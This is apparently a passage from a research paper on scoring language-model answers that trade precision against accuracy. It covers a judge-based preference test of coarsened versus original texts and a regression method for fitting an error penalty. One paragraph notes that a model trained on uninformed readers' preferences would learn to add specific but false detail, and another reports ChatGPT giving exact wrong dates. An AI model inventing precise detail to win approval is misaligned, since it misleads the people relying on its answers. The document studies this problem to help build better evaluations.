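Readers may take exactness as a sign of accuracy. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers regard an estimate in finer units as more precise and have more confidence in it, even though "1 year", "12 months" and "365 days" describe the same length of time. A company could therefore make an estimate more convincing by changing only the units.

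Trusting precise answers makes sense if speakers are exact only when they know a lot. The people in Yaniv and Foster's studies came close to this, since their narrow ranges had much smaller errors than their wide ones. The cue fails when a speaker gives exact answers regardless of knowledge, as ChatGPT did about Mark Bils's birthday. A reader who saw one of its three wrong dates next to "1958" could not have told that the vaguer answer was better, and the full date might well have looked more competent.

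A score fitted to the choices of uninformed readers could therefore be worse than exact match. Exact match gives wrong dates no credit, but readers who can't check the dates might reward every wrong one. A model trained on those preferences would learn to add detail whether or not it was true.

Showing readers the correct answer solves this problem but creates a smaller one, because a reader who sees only one answer from each system can be swayed by luck. If a respondent is 5% sure of a day and happens to be right, "14 March 1962" looks much better than "1962", though it was a reckless answer. Readers should therefore see a batch of answers from each system, with the correct answers beside them, so that they can judge how often each system is wrong.

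### Choosing between original and coarser texts

The judges in a preference test by Goren and colleagues could check facts, which makes them partly informed readers. Each of the test's 100 pairs of long texts contained a model's original response and a version in which Selective Abstraction had coarsened doubtful claims. The pairs covered the study's five models and two benchmarks equally, with confidence thresholds of 50, 70, 80 and 90.

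The main judge was a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged every pair three times. It was instructed to take the position of the person who had asked, pick the more useful response overall, weigh correctness together with relevant detail, and not favour a text for its length. It could look up two web sources per pair and wasn't told which text was which. The table shows the majority verdicts.

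| Model that wrote the texts | Coarser text preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| All | 58 | 21 | 21 |

Across the other four models, the coarser texts win 55 comparisons and lose 9, but for GPT-5.2 they win 3 and lose 12. If the judge had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.2's would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and one such result is less surprising among five models. Still, the reversal is plausible because GPT-5.2 had fewer errors to remove. In a separate test of speed, between 79% and 92% of the claims in the two gpt-oss models' unedited texts lacked support, so coarsening could help those texts a great deal.

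The judge's reasons fit this explanation. When the judge preferred GPT-5.2's original text, the two versions were often equally correct or shared the same mistake, and the original was more specific, better organised or more complete. When it preferred the coarser version, that version had removed an important error and kept enough of the answer.

This pattern supports a score that rewards detail and penalises errors. Plain accuracy would score two equally correct texts the same and ignore the detail that decided many of the GPT-5.2 comparisons. A measure of information alone would favour the originals for all five models. The results don't show how large the penalty for an error should be, because Goren and colleagues report which text won but not how many errors each pair contained.

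People preferred the coarser texts at every threshold tested, with 12 wins and 4 losses at 50 and 17 wins and 6 losses at 90. Each threshold had only 25 pairs, so the small differences between thresholds mean little. The test stopped at 90, below the threshold of 98 that produced the vaguest version of the George Cukor biography, and people might like texts that vague much less.

The judge may not be reliable. Its three passes all agreed on 67 of the 100 pairs, but passes of the same model can share biases. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority on 25 (83.3%). With so few pairs, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. Goren and colleagues say they did their manual checks themselves, so this person was presumably one of them rather than an ordinary user.

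### Fitting a score to users' choices

An evaluator can use choices like these to set the penalty in a utility instead of picking it by hand. The people choosing should resemble the intended users and see the correct answers. The questions should come from real use where possible, because none of the experiments above involved people asking a language model their own questions. The psychologists' participants judged or produced estimates for a researcher's questions, and Goren and colleagues used a model to simulate the user.

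Each choice can compare two batches of answers. Suppose one system answers 20 questions with years and gets some of them wrong, while another answers the same questions with decades and gets them all right. With the normalised gain and a thousand-year prior, a true year earns 0.54 and a true decade 0.36. If a share e of the years is wrong and each error costs c, the two batches are worth the same when

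0.54(1 − e) − ce = 0.36.

The evaluator varies e to find the point at which users stop preferring the years. The table shows the penalty this point implies and the answer the respondent in the running example should then give.

| Share of wrong years at which users switch to decades | Implied penalty c | Best answer in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0 | 1962 |
| 20% | 0.36 | the 1960s |
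| 10% | 1.26 | the 1960s |
| 5% | 3.06 | the 20th century |

Ellinger and Groh's penalty of 1 corresponds to users who switch when about 12% of the years are wrong. That seems reasonable for general curiosity, but someone checking dates for a legal document might switch at a much lower error rate.

Real users won't all switch at the same point, and they will sometimes choose inconsistently. A standard way to allow for this is to let the probability of choosing batch A over batch B depend on the difference in their utilities:

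P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)])).

A batch's utility U is its average gain minus its error rate times a penalty c, and β measures how consistently people choose the batch with the higher utility. The model is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in average gain and error rate between the two batches. The coefficient on gain is β and the coefficient on errors is −βc, so dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives c. If the coefficients are 8 and −10, c is 1.25.

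If the finer batch always has more errors by the same amount, the regression can't separate the effect of errors from the effect of detail. Some pairs should therefore have the same error rate at different grains, and others the same grain with different error rates. Some batches should include "I don't know", because it scores zero under the formula and users may value it differently. The evaluator should also randomise which batch comes first and keep the wording and units alike, so that people don't prefer "365 days" to "1 year" just because of how it is worded.

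For numerical ranges, the same regression can estimate the weight in Yaniv and Foster's loss. Its inputs would be the error divided by the width, and the logarithm of the width. Adding a third input, set to 1 when the range contains the truth and 0 otherwise, would test whether people give separate credit for containing the truth. Researchers could also check whether people give credit for near misses outside numerical ranges. A wrong year may seem close to the truth, but it isn't clear that anyone would prefer an answer that names a neighbouring city to one that names the correct country.

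The fitted score then has to predict choices about new questions. The evaluator should set aside whole questions, not just some of the pairs for each question, because a model could otherwise learn that people want an exact year for one particular film. The score should predict these choices better than simple rules such as "choose the batch with fewer errors" and "choose the finer batch". The evaluator should also compare it with a threshold rule, because users may accept any error rate up to some limit and reject everything above it.

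A good score won't predict every choice, because users disagree. If the majority is the same size for every pair of answers and two users agree 75% of the time, the best possible score would match about 85% of individual choices. Fitting c separately for different groups of users shows whether the disagreement is mostly noise or reflects different needs. If doctors switch at 3% and quiz players at 25%, one average penalty would suit neither group.
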